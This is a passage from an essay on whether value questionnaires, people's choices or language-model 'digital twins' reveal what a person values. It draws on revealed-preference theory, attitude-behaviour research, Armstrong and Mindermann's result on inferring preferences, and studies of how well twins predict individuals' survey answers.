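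If Marta makes up her mind by answering, her answer has a kind of authority that a report of values she already held would lack, because nobody else can make up her mind for her. If she marks 6 for nature and then does nothing about it, a report would look mistaken, but she could have made a genuine commitment and then failed to live up to it or changed her mind. A commitment is therefore a weaker basis for predicting what she will do, at least until she has kept to it for a while.

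Two sets of experiments suggest that working out the reasons for a value can strengthen people's commitment to it. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) found that people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated members of two arbitrary groups more equally. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) found that people who had worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a later message against it. Neither result shows how long the effect lasted.

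The experiment in the park is awkward for Moran because respondents seemed to commit themselves to one view when they marked the form and to the opposite view a few minutes later. He could reply that the second time they were explaining an answer they thought they had already given, rather than making up their minds. To find out what they were committed to, a researcher would have to reveal the trick, show them both statements and ask which one they stood by.

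If answering a question can settle what was open before, asking it can change what the researcher wants to measure. Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw this conclusion in *Constructive Alignment* from studies in which people's preferences depended on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. They write about AI systems that influence what their users want, but the point also applies to a paper questionnaire.

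On the PVQ, however, Marta compares herself with a stranger, which encourages her to look at herself from the outside, as the gambler does when he studies his record. The questionnaire is not designed to get people to make up their minds, so her 4 is probably closer to an estimate than to a commitment.

### Wanting to look good

People may also change their answers because of what others will think of them. If Marta has a stored value and looks it up, she knows that power matters to her and misreports it as low because it sounds bad. An anonymous form should then help, since she has nobody to impress.

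If a respondent composes her answer when she is asked, there may be no truer answer behind it. Zaller and Feldman suggest that this explains many cases in which people seem to be saying what is acceptable. People are unsure what they think, and the situation makes one consideration weigh more. In 1986, 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan in one poll and 23% in another. The second poll used black interviewers, who introduced it as a study of what black Americans think. Some respondents may have hidden their views from one set of interviewers or the other, but others may just have had different considerations in mind.

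Bardi and colleagues cite a review which concluded that the wish to look good does not distort scores on the older Schwartz Value Survey. Researchers usually check this by seeing whether people who present themselves favourably on other questions also score higher on admirable values. This check can miss a bias that everyone shares. If all respondents rate kindness one point too high, their relative positions stay the same, so no correlation appears. Centring would not remove the extra point either.

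If Marta's answer is a commitment, wanting to look good doesn't necessarily make it false. If she marks 6 only to impress the researcher, she hasn't committed herself to anything. But she might mark 6 because she wants to be someone who cares for nature and intends to become one, and then her wish to be admirable is part of why she adopts the value. If she told a friend this, the friend could remind her of it when she booked her next flight, whereas only she could hold herself to an answer on an anonymous form.

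## When answers and choices disagree, which shows what the person values?

Suppose that nature is the highest of Marta's 19 scores, and that she flies somewhere every month. Kesberg and Keller (2018), in *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life*, would expect someone who cares about protecting nature to try to act accordingly wherever she is, at least to some extent. Marta recycles at home, but a year of flights probably does more harm than her recycling does good. At least six things could explain this:

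- *Insincerity.* She doesn't care much about nature and marked 6 because it sounded good.
- *Weakness of will.* Every month she means to take the train, and every month she puts off booking until only flights are left.
- *Constraint.* Her job requires her to visit a client on an island.
- *Ignorance.* She pays the airline a small fee to plant trees and believes that this cancels out the damage.
- *A stronger rival value.* She flies to see her father, who is ill, and would do so whatever the damage.
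- *A wrong score.* Her concern for nature is mild, but nobody she knows has any, so she rated herself too high.

Marta's score may be accurate if weakness, constraint or ignorance explains the mismatch between her answers and her choices, but not if the explanation is insincerity or a wrong score. The father is a harder case, because Marta scores lower on caring about people close to her than on caring about nature, yet she puts him first every month.

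Marta's answers and her choice need not contradict each other, because an act can do a lot for one value and very little for another. Suppose nature has a weight of 5 for her and her father's comfort a weight of 4. Cancelling one visit would spare nature 1 unit of harm and deprive her father of 3 units of comfort. Cancelling then gains 5 × 1 = 5 and loses 4 × 3 = 12, so she flies, although nature matters more to her in general. The units are invented, and the PVQ could not supply them because it measures how important nature is to her, not how much damage she would accept for a visit.

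### What a choice reveals

Economists have traditionally looked at what people choose and ignored what they say. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that did not depend on satisfaction, which is hard to observe. If Marta can afford either two flights or one flight and one train journey, and she buys two flights, she has revealed a preference for two flights. Samuelson required only that her choices be consistent, meaning that she must not buy the flight and the train journey on another occasion when she could afford two flights. If a person's choices obey a somewhat stronger version of this rule, an economist can assign numbers to the options so that the person always picks the affordable option with the highest number. These numbers, called utilities, only summarize the person's choices.

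Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists' policy analysis almost always treats revealed preferences as "normative", meaning they represent a person's true interests. They think this is sometimes reasonable. For example, when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, nobody needs to look for a deeper preference. By the same reasoning, Marta's choice to fly would show her true preference, regardless of her questionnaire answers.

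In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen criticized the view that utility is only a summary of a person's choices. Under that view, everyone who chooses consistently maximizes their own utility, whether they are an egoist or a saint, so we learn nothing about why they act. Sen distinguished two motives for responding to other people's suffering, sympathy and commitment. If it makes you sick to hear that someone is being tortured, you act from sympathy, and helping also relieves your own distress. You act from commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than another available option.

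Suppose Marta gave up flying out of commitment and hated every hour on the train. An economist who inferred her welfare from her choices would conclude that she enjoyed the journeys. A neighbour who had no interest in nature but was terrified of flying would make the same choices. Sen suggested that people also rank their own rankings of options, an idea close to Frankfurt's levels of desire. Marta may act on one ranking while thinking it would be morally better to have another, and her travel choices show only the one she acts on.

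The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees with Sen about commitment. He takes a person's preferences to reflect everything that matters to her when she compares the options, including her moral principles. But he rejects the idea that choices alone reveal preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. If Marta believes the airline's trees make up for the harm of her flight, she thinks the fast trip and the slow one are both harmless. Her choice then shows that she prefers speed when nature is not at stake. To learn whether she prefers speed to nature, an observer has to know what she believes about flying. He would need to know her preferences to infer those beliefs from her choices, so the easiest solution is to ask her.

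### Conditions under which choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues describe five conditions in which people's choices are likely to differ from what is in their interest. Most of their evidence comes from American savings and investments, but all five conditions could apply to Marta's travel.

People often accept whatever happens if they do nothing. When new employees at four companies had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% to 96% were members. The two groups are unlikely to have cared so differently about their old age. Similarly, if the booking website at Marta's office offers a flight first, her bookings may partly reflect that order rather than her values.

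People's preferences are less clear when a default has such an effect. *Nudging to donate organs* discusses several possibilities for people who follow the default because they take it for a recommendation. They may have no settled preference between the options and let the expert decide, or they may prefer whatever the expert recommends, in which case they get what they want under either default. Their choices alone don't show which of these is true.

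Complexity also affects choices. In one study of savings plans, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds offered. When two firms offered employees a single ready-made option, participation was 10 to 22 percentage points higher. A train journey through three countries, with a separate ticket for each, may put Marta off in the same way.

A third condition is lack of experience. New credit-card holders learn from their bills. They pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and each fee they pay makes them about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Marta never sees the damage her own flights do, so twenty years of flying would teach her little about it. Marketing can also mislead people. Investment funds that hold the same 500 shares charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in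 service do not explain the range. Marta is exposed to marketing too, since her airline gives her points.

The fifth condition is that costs and benefits come at different times. Many people discount anything that is not happening now. Suppose that booking a train costs Marta 4 units of bother on the evening she does it and brings her 6 units of satisfaction a month later, and that she halves the value of everything in the future. When she thinks about it weeks ahead, both the bother and the satisfaction are in the future:

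−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

On the evening itself, only the satisfaction is:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

In January she decides to book trains from March onwards, but in March she buys a plane ticket instead. If she could have committed in January, she would have revealed a preference for trains. Her choices alone do not show which preference to take as hers.

Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect remedies. Researchers can make people choose without a default. When employees had to state whether they wanted to join a savings plan, the share who joined was between the shares under automatic enrolment and non-enrolment defaults, slightly closer to automatic enrolment. Researchers can also give more weight to people with experience or training, or build a statistical model that includes people's errors. Finally, they can average many people's choices so that random mistakes cancel,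 though an average would not tell them much about Marta.

Beshears and colleagues also want economists to consider what people report. In the United States, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to. Their attempts support what they said. At one company, two thirds of employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. They may still have meant it, because retirement saving combines most of the conditions that make choices misleading. But some of those conditions affect answers too. For example, Marta faces no consequences if she overrates how much she cares about nature.

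Their standard is also a person's interests, which are not the same as her values. If Marta took the train out of commitment, against her interests, her choice might still show what she values.

### How closely conduct follows values

Like Marta, people often act differently from how they answer. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread hostility to Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later, he wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than 90% of the 128 who replied said no.

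LaPiere's study became the standard example of a gap between what people say and what they do, but it is a poor test. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk at the desk. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerk saw a well-dressed couple with a white professor. The gap was also the opposite of Marta's, since people behaved better than their answers suggested.

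In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies and found that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. In 1995 Stephen Kraus published a meta-analysis of 88 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.38. Both reviews covered attitudes toward particular things, and such attitudes should be easier to connect with particular acts than broad values are.

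How closely values relate to behaviour depends on the value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found strong relations with everyday behaviour for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suspected that social norms were partly responsible. Nearly everyone helps a friend who asks, including people who would rather not, so how much a person values benevolence makes little difference to whether they help.

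The correlations also depend on who reports the behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz used people's own reports as well as reports from others who knew them, and the relations with other people's reports were generally weaker. When Marta describes both her values and her conduct, her picture of herself as a nature lover can raise both ratings. A friend's report avoids this problem but creates another, because the friend sees only some of what she does. Suppose the true correlation were 0.50, the nature score had a reliability of 0.87, as in the Cardiff sample, and a friend's report had a reliability of 0.50. The researcher should then expect to observe only

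0.50 × √(0.87 × 0.50) = 0.33

A correlation based on self-reports may therefore be too high, and one based on friends' reports too low.

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* reports correlations between people's centred value scores and their political behaviour. Among 2,849 adults from the Rome region, voting for the centre-right in 2001 correlated −0.28 with universalism and +0.20 with security. Among 1,244 French respondents, political activism correlated +0.28 with universalism and −0.31 with security. These correlations are weak, but in the Italian data those for income, education, age and other background characteristics were even weaker, at below 0.08.

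We can learn little about one person from a correlation of 0.30. Suppose Marta's nature score is one standard deviation above average. The best guess is that her conduct is 0.3 standard deviations greener than average. But if scores and conduct both follow a bell-shaped curve, the conduct of 95% of people with her score would fall between about 1.6 standard deviations below average and 2.2 above, compared with 2 below and 2 above for people in general. Frequent flyers should be only slightly less common among people who score as high as Marta than among people in general.

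Predictions improve when researchers also consider the values that an act works against. In one study, 90 Israeli students each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice meant giving up a small amount so that the other person got the most. Benevolence correlated 0.38 with cooperating, and power −0.37. Of the students who scored high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups. These groups must have been small, and values have not predicted choices in every such game. Still, students who valued both power and benevolence behaved much like those who valued neither, as we would expect if the two values offset each other.

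The average correlation may also not apply to Marta. Lee, Bardi and colleagues write in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that research usually finds weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour, but they propose that the relation is stronger among people who consider the value important. If so, monthly flights are more surprising in someone who ranks nature first than in someone who ranks it in the middle.

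Even a strong correlation would not show that the values came first. Schwartz notes that people tend to upgrade values they can easily act on and downgrade those they can't. Someone who moves to a town with good trains may give up flying for convenience and later come to think of herself as someone who cares for nature. But there is some evidence that values affect conduct. In experiments by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland, reminding people of a value made those who held it more likely to act on it. So Marta's answer could also be right if nature doesn't cross her mind when she books.

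### Opposite goals behind the same choices

However many choices an observer sees, some of them mistaken, they cannot work out what Marta is after without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a group of methods that computer scientists use to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They describe a person by two things, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation by how well it serves the person's goals. The planner, p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns these scores into behaviour, p(R), which is all the observer sees.

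Suppose Marta can fly or take the train, and she flies. Three explanations fit:

| What Marta wants | Score for flying | Score for the train | How she chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To fly | +1 | 0 | Picks the higher score | She flies |
| Not to fly | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower score | She flies |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Flies regardless | She flies |

The trick in the second row works for any explanation of anybody's behaviour. If the sign of every reward R is reversed, and the planner p reverses the signs back before choosing, the behaviour is the same, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). If Marta takes the train whenever a fast one runs, one observer will conclude that she likes speed. Another can still maintain that she hates speed and always chooses against her own preference. Both will predict the same journeys, so watching her for longer doesn't help. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong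 and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, in any reasonable programming language, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original because it adds only two changes of sign. Explanations like the one in the third row are among the simplest because they just repeat what Marta does. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how bad they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this makes its program considerably longer.

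People with different values can often make the same choice because they also hold different beliefs about its consequences. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a household that saves little. It may care little about the future and have a good idea of what its health care will cost, or it may care a great deal and underestimate the cost. Similarly, Marta may fly because she knows the damage it does and cares more about speed, or because she cares more about nature but underestimates the damage. An adviser would want to know which, because telling her the facts would help only if she underestimates the damage.

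It is tempting to reply that we need only assume people are roughly rational. Many computer scientists do this with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain and criticize. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the expected utility of the option and β is how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose Jonas flies on nine trips out of twelve and takes the train on three. His odds of flying are 3 to 1, so

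β × (U of flying − U of the train) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

If β is positive, he prefers flying, whereas a negative β would mean that he prefers the train but tends to pick the option he likes less. Assuming only that β is positive rules out the second explanation, and this seems a modest assumption.

But this assumption doesn't rule out the more realistic explanations, because the formula treats errors as random and people's errors are often systematic. If Jonas flies because he believes the airline's trees make up for the emissions, the formula counts his flights as evidence that he prefers flying, and more data only makes that wrong conclusion look more certain. Researchers can add known biases to the model one at a time, but they may miss some. They can also let the model learn the biases along with the preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the model then needs some limit on the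 kinds of error people make, or Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions. The proof establishes that these cannot come from watching behaviour alone. Modest assumptions are probably enough to rule out the possibility that Marta hates speed, but an observer needs much more specific ones to find out whether she is ignorant, weak-willed or devoted to her father.

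Filling in a questionnaire is behaviour too. In principle, Marta could care least about nature and mark every item the wrong way round. We trust her answers because we assume that people mostly mark the portraits that resemble them, and neither her answers nor her choices can prove that assumption. Having both is still useful because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Wanting to impress a researcher might distort her rating of the nature lover, for example, while procrastination might keep her from booking a flight.

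### Answers, choices and reflection

Someone who gives answers priority will keep Marta's score and look for something that explains the flights. This is reasonable because the questions are about nature in general, without timetables, prices or a sick father, and Marta knows things about her reasons that people watching her fly can't see. But if answers always take priority, nothing a person does could count against a sincere answer. If Marta could take a fast train to the same place, knew exactly how flying harms nature, had nobody to visit, and still flew every month for twenty years without regret, we would stop believing that nature came first for her. She might too if someone pointed it out.

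Giving choices priority avoids this. A high mark requires no sacrifice from Marta, but she would lose a day by taking the train, so taking it would be good evidence that she cares. However, nobody can interpret her choices without first deciding what she believes, which options she thinks she has and what kinds of mistake she makes. Much of that information comes from what people tell us, so a theory that gives choices priority over answers has usually relied on answers already.

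On a third view, answers and choices are both fallible evidence of something else, such as what Marta would endorse if she were calm and well informed and had thought about the conflict between nature and her trips. This explains why we discount answers people give to impress and choices they make in ignorance. The view also resembles Watson's and Lewis's accounts of values, and most people would agree that it describes what they are trying to find out when they think hard about their own lives.

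However, there may be no single thing that Marta would endorse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Marta's conclusion may likewise depend on whether she first reads about melting glaciers or talks to her father. Reflection and experience can also change the person doing the endorsing. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who might come to love salad and despise meat. It is not obvious whether to consult the person before or after that change.

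Economists who look for "true" preferences face the same problem. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that they used to assume people's preferences were complete, consistent and unaffected by irrelevant details, until behavioural research found systematic exceptions. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, mentions a study of two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. *Be Happy* reports the worry that if biases are so common, nobody may be able to identify the preferences people would have without them.

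This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply equally to every question Marta might consider. Almost any kind of informed reflection would probably lead her to give up her trust in the airline's tree planting, but probably not to decide that her father doesn't matter. On such points, the third view gives a definite answer and is the best of the three. But she may reach a different conclusion each time she considers how much damage a visit is worth. In that case, she has no settled answer that her score or her flights could represent correctly or incorrectly.

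Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but a researcher can show Marta her score and a list of her flights and ask what she makes of them. She may give a plausible excuse, as the shoppers did with the stockings, so the researcher should also check whether she flies less once the excuse no longer applies. If she says she didn't know about the damage, she should fly less once she does. If she blames the booking website, her employer could list trains first to see whether she books them. If she says she flies only for her father's sake, she should fly less after he moves in with her.

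## How well does a profile predict what its owner will say and do?

Someone who uses Marta's scores only to predict what she will do can ignore why she flies. The conservation charity that writes to people with high scores for nature only needs them to donate more often than other people do. Researchers have recently tested predictions about individuals on a large scale with digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Most twins receive far more data than a value profile contains, such as hundreds of survey answers or a long interview, so their results probably overestimate how well 19 scores could predict.

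### Simulating a thousand Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults talk to an automated interviewer about their lives and views for about two hours. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

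A language model received different parts of this information and predicted each person's answers to 150 GSS questions. It never saw the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and the researchers dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The version of November 2026, which repeats the analysis with a newer model, reports these results:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
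|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic data | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the commonest answer requires no information about anyone in particular, so it is a sensible starting point. Measured from there, the combined data closed about two thirds of the gap to people's agreement with themselves:

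(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 0.67

By the same calculation, survey answers alone closed half of the gap and demographic data closed about a twentieth. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the retest figure instead, which makes the result look more impressive. The combined twins score 92% on that measure, but guessing the most common answer scores 75%.

Predictive accuracy can also exceed the retest figure. In Zaller and Feldman's model, a woman who favours public spending 80% of the time gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time. An observer who always predicts that she will favour it is right 80% of the time, which is more accurate than using her previous answer to predict her next one.

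The twins could get many of these answers right without working out what people value. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, a twin can reasonably infer that they probably have no supervisor at work, without knowing anything about their values. Randomly deleting 80% of each interview also lowered accuracy only slightly, from 69.4% to 67.1%.

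In the games, by contrast, richer data did not improve the predictions. In one game, a participant divides money with another person, who has no say. In others, participants decide whether to trust a partner or contribute to a common pot. With each choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, twins with demographic data missed by 0.27 on average, and twins with interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for improvement.

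Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how these translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Alternatively, the data may have contained useful clues that the model failed to use, since the Israeli students' scores for benevolence and power in Schwartz's study were related to how they divided money. The twins' choices were also closer than people's to those that would earn the most, whichever data the twins received. This tendency may have outweighed whatever the interviews revealed about a participant's generosity.

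### Twins in nineteen new studies

Other researchers have been less successful with twins. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In their first test, the twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as the participants' own retest answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as what they thought of hiring algorithms and whether they would share a piece of misinformation. Each twin had all of its owner's earlier answers and took the same studies.

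Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 misses by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Twins built from 500 of a person's answers averaged 0.748, only 0.014 higher than a model with no information about the person, which scored 0.734. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

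The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across participants between people's answers and their twins' answers. It is high when the people who give higher answers have twins that do too. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins with demographic data. Suppose a charity wrote to the half of people with the highest predicted donations. If both sets of answers follow a bell-shaped curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 56% of those people would belong to the more generous half, compared with 50% if the charity chose people at random. Other language models and settings did little better, with a best correlation of 0.23.

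Peng's team grouped the twins' errors into five distortions:

- The twins were too alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic data than to those of their owners.
- They represented some groups better than others, with higher accuracy for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
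- They leaned in certain directions. For example, they gave more trusting answers about other people and accepted hiring algorithms more readily.
- They were too rational and too well informed, and tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes.

### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

In the first test on Twin-2K-500, twins were nearly as accurate as people's own retest, while in the second, their answers hardly distinguished one person from another. Both results can be true, as a small example shows. Four people use the usual scale from 1 to 6 to rate a portrait of someone who cares for her friends. One predictor gives everyone the average answer, 5, and the other uses a twin of each person.

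| | Own answer | Average for everyone | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Marta | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Tomas | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Ines | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 80% |
| Correlation across people | | none | 1 |

The average is off by half a point, which is a tenth of the five-point distance between the ends of the scale, so its accuracy is 90%. The twins are off by a whole point every time, so their accuracy is 80%. But the twins put the four people in exactly the right order, while the average doesn't show how they differ. The twins are therefore more useful for finding out which of the four cares most for friends, and the average is more useful for finding out how people like them answer in general.

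Something similar happened in the games that Park and colleagues studied. When they trained a smaller model on other participants' choices, its average error fell to 0.24, lower than any twin's, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

A correlation can also mislead if researchers calculate it across one person's answers to different questions. Suppose Marta marks 5 for caring about friends, 5 for nature and 1 for power, and people on average mark 5, 4 and 2. The average profile correlates 0.94 with hers, although it contains no information about her. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations this way in the earlier version of their study and got much higher figures than Peng's team did. Value profiles can have the same problem because most people put caring for those close to them near the top and power near the bottom. A predicted profile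 can therefore closely resemble Marta's just because hers resembles most people's.

### Separating the person from the average

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used the same idea to re-examine four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and Peng's new studies. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. If people on average mark 5 for caring about friends and Jonas marks 4, his deviation is −1. A twin has to predict these deviations to show that it captures anything about Jonas himself.

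In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In a reconstruction of the first test of Twin-2K-500, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while the average answer reached 92.6%. The twins' predicted deviations from the average explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's real deviations, depending on the dataset. In Peng's studies, the best of the twins explained 4.4%, a correlation of about 0.21.

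Low figures would be no surprise if the deviations were mostly noise, as Converse thought many opinions were. But Twin-2K-500 asked people some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation was stable:

- 54.8% was stable and specific to the question, as when someone supports one policy more than most people do but not another;
- 6.4% was a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers to most questions;
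- 38.8% was noise.

No twin can predict the noise, so the best possible figure for Twin-2K-500 was 61.2%. The twins reached 5.3%. They recovered about a third of the general tendency, which is the kind of difference between people that centring removes from a value profile. They recovered only about a tenth of the much larger part that was specific to the question, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it.

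The earlier records contained information about individuals that the twins did not use. A fairly simple statistical method learned from other participants how their records related to their answers to each question. It then used the records to account for 15.4% of the variation in the deviations on Twin-2K-500, more than the language model did. The language model did not have those other answers to learn from, so the comparison does not show that it reasoned badly.

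Ahn and colleagues' findings don't refute Park's result, because Park's twins did 13.5 points better than guessing the most common answer. Park's team also compared each twin with a model that had no information about the person. Twins with only demographic data matched this model's answers 75% of the time and their owner's 61% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers matched the model 64% of the time and their owner 73% of the time, so their answers reflected something about the individuals. The newer language model may explain part of their success, but the questions were also very different.

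### Questions that resemble the input

When Park and colleagues predicted a GSS answer from survey data, they withheld that answer but kept the person's other GSS answers. If Marta has already said how much she trusts the courts and the press, her trust in Congress is easier to predict. Park and colleagues describe surveys as predicting like with like, and survey data worked better than interviews for the attitude questions. Interviews worked better for questions about work, background, religion and well-being.

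The new studies by Peng's team had much less in common with the 500 questions in the twins' records. Marta's scores on personality and reasoning tests may be of little use in predicting whether she would share a particular article. The results for Twin-2K-500 suggest that this kind of similarity matters. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people. On 29 other questions they recovered less than one hundredth, although about as much of the variation was stable.

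A German study also supports this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey that covers work, health, income, housing and attitudes. They chose 183 questions at random to predict and gave the models up to 766 others. The correlation across people reached 0.59, three times the average in Peng's studies. At that level, about 70% of the people a charity picked from the predicted top half would be in the actual top half.

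Kinzinger and Hartmann think their survey contains more information about individuals per question. They may be right, but a random split also leaves many known questions that are similar to each missing one, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. For example, someone's answers to some questions about their job can help predict their answers to others. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to withhold all the questions on a subject, such as housing, and predict those answers from the rest.

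Training on similar questions can make a twin look better in the same way. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on answers from 170 social science studies. Its predictions accounted for 7.6% of the variation in people's deviations in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not been trained on. An ordinary language model without this training accounted for 1.8% in the same 40 studies.

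### The rest of a values survey

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test closer to the subject of values in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*. They built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog by turning the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into statements, such as that the person does not believe in life after death. A language model reads up to 200 of someone's statements and predicts which statements the person chose on 39 other questions. The main test covered 800 people, and in its simpler version the model only had to pick the right side of an issue.

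GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, predicted a person's answers correctly 63.5% of the time when given 200 of that person's other answers. It scored 54.8% with no information about the person and 60.3% with only demographic data. Giving everyone the majority answer from around the world was slightly more accurate than all of these, at 65.0%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographic data are no substitute for a precise description of someone's values. Their results for GPT-4o give this only limited support. In the harder version of the test, which had finer answer options, GPT-4o scored 40.7% when given demographic data and 35.6% when given 200 of the person's answers.

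The answers contained more information than GPT-4o used. One method found the people whose known answers were most like the respondent's and predicted the answer most of them had given. It scored 73.7% in the simpler version. A much smaller language model, trained on other people's answers to the same questions, scored 74.7%.

The newer model in Park's study, however, needed no such training. Given a person's other survey answers, it predicted their GSS answers ten points better than always guessing the most common answer. When it also had the interview, it matched a statistical method that had learned from other participants' answers to the questions being predicted. So a language model can now learn a good deal from known answers, at least when the new questions come from the same survey. But the new analysis of older twins by Ahn and colleagues shows that we can't assume this for every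 model and set of questions.

### Do answers only resemble answers?

Suppose a twin given Marta's questionnaire correctly predicts most of her answers to a second survey. We would naturally conclude that the questionnaire captured what she values. If nature matters to her, that should affect her answers about petrol taxes, whaling and a new airport. A score that helped predict all three would fit the sort of network that Cronbach and Meehl wanted validation to establish. If a score predicted nothing beyond the questionnaire, we would have little reason to think it measured anything important.

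But a method can predict answers without representing values. The one that looked for similar respondents in the World Values Survey had no score for nature or security and copied the majority answer of people who had answered alike. Such people probably share values to some extent, which could explain why the method worked. But they are also likely to share a country, a religion and an age group, and perhaps a habit of agreeing with whatever they read. Any of these could make their answers similar in another survey too.

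People's earlier answers to the same question were the best predictor in the analysis of Twin-2K-500, but they explain the least about why people answer as they do. Marta's March answer to the item about the nature lover may predict her April answer even if she misread the item both times.

Prediction also seems to get worse as the outcome becomes less like the input. Predictions were best for questions in the same survey and much weaker for new studies, and richer data did not help at all with paid choices. We would expect this if answers mostly resembled other answers. However, poor prediction does not show that a profile fails to capture people's values, because several of Peng's outcomes, such as how much people know about hidden fees, have little to do with their values.

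A more informative test than predicting another survey answer would use the 19 scores alone to predict something outside a questionnaire. For example, researchers could test whether scores for nature predict who takes the train once an employer lists trains first among travel options. They would have to compare people of similar age, income and politics, and check that the scores predict better than a single question about recent travel. Success would show that the scores contain information about behavior that these simpler sources lack.

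Even correct predictions would not settle whether a person's conduct comes from something they value. A twin with access to Anton's records might correctly predict both that he will be at the casino tonight and that he will mark "very much like me" beside the gambler. If the twin then described gambling as one of his values, it would be wrong, and checking its predictions would not reveal the mistake.

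## What does a profile leave out of who a person is?

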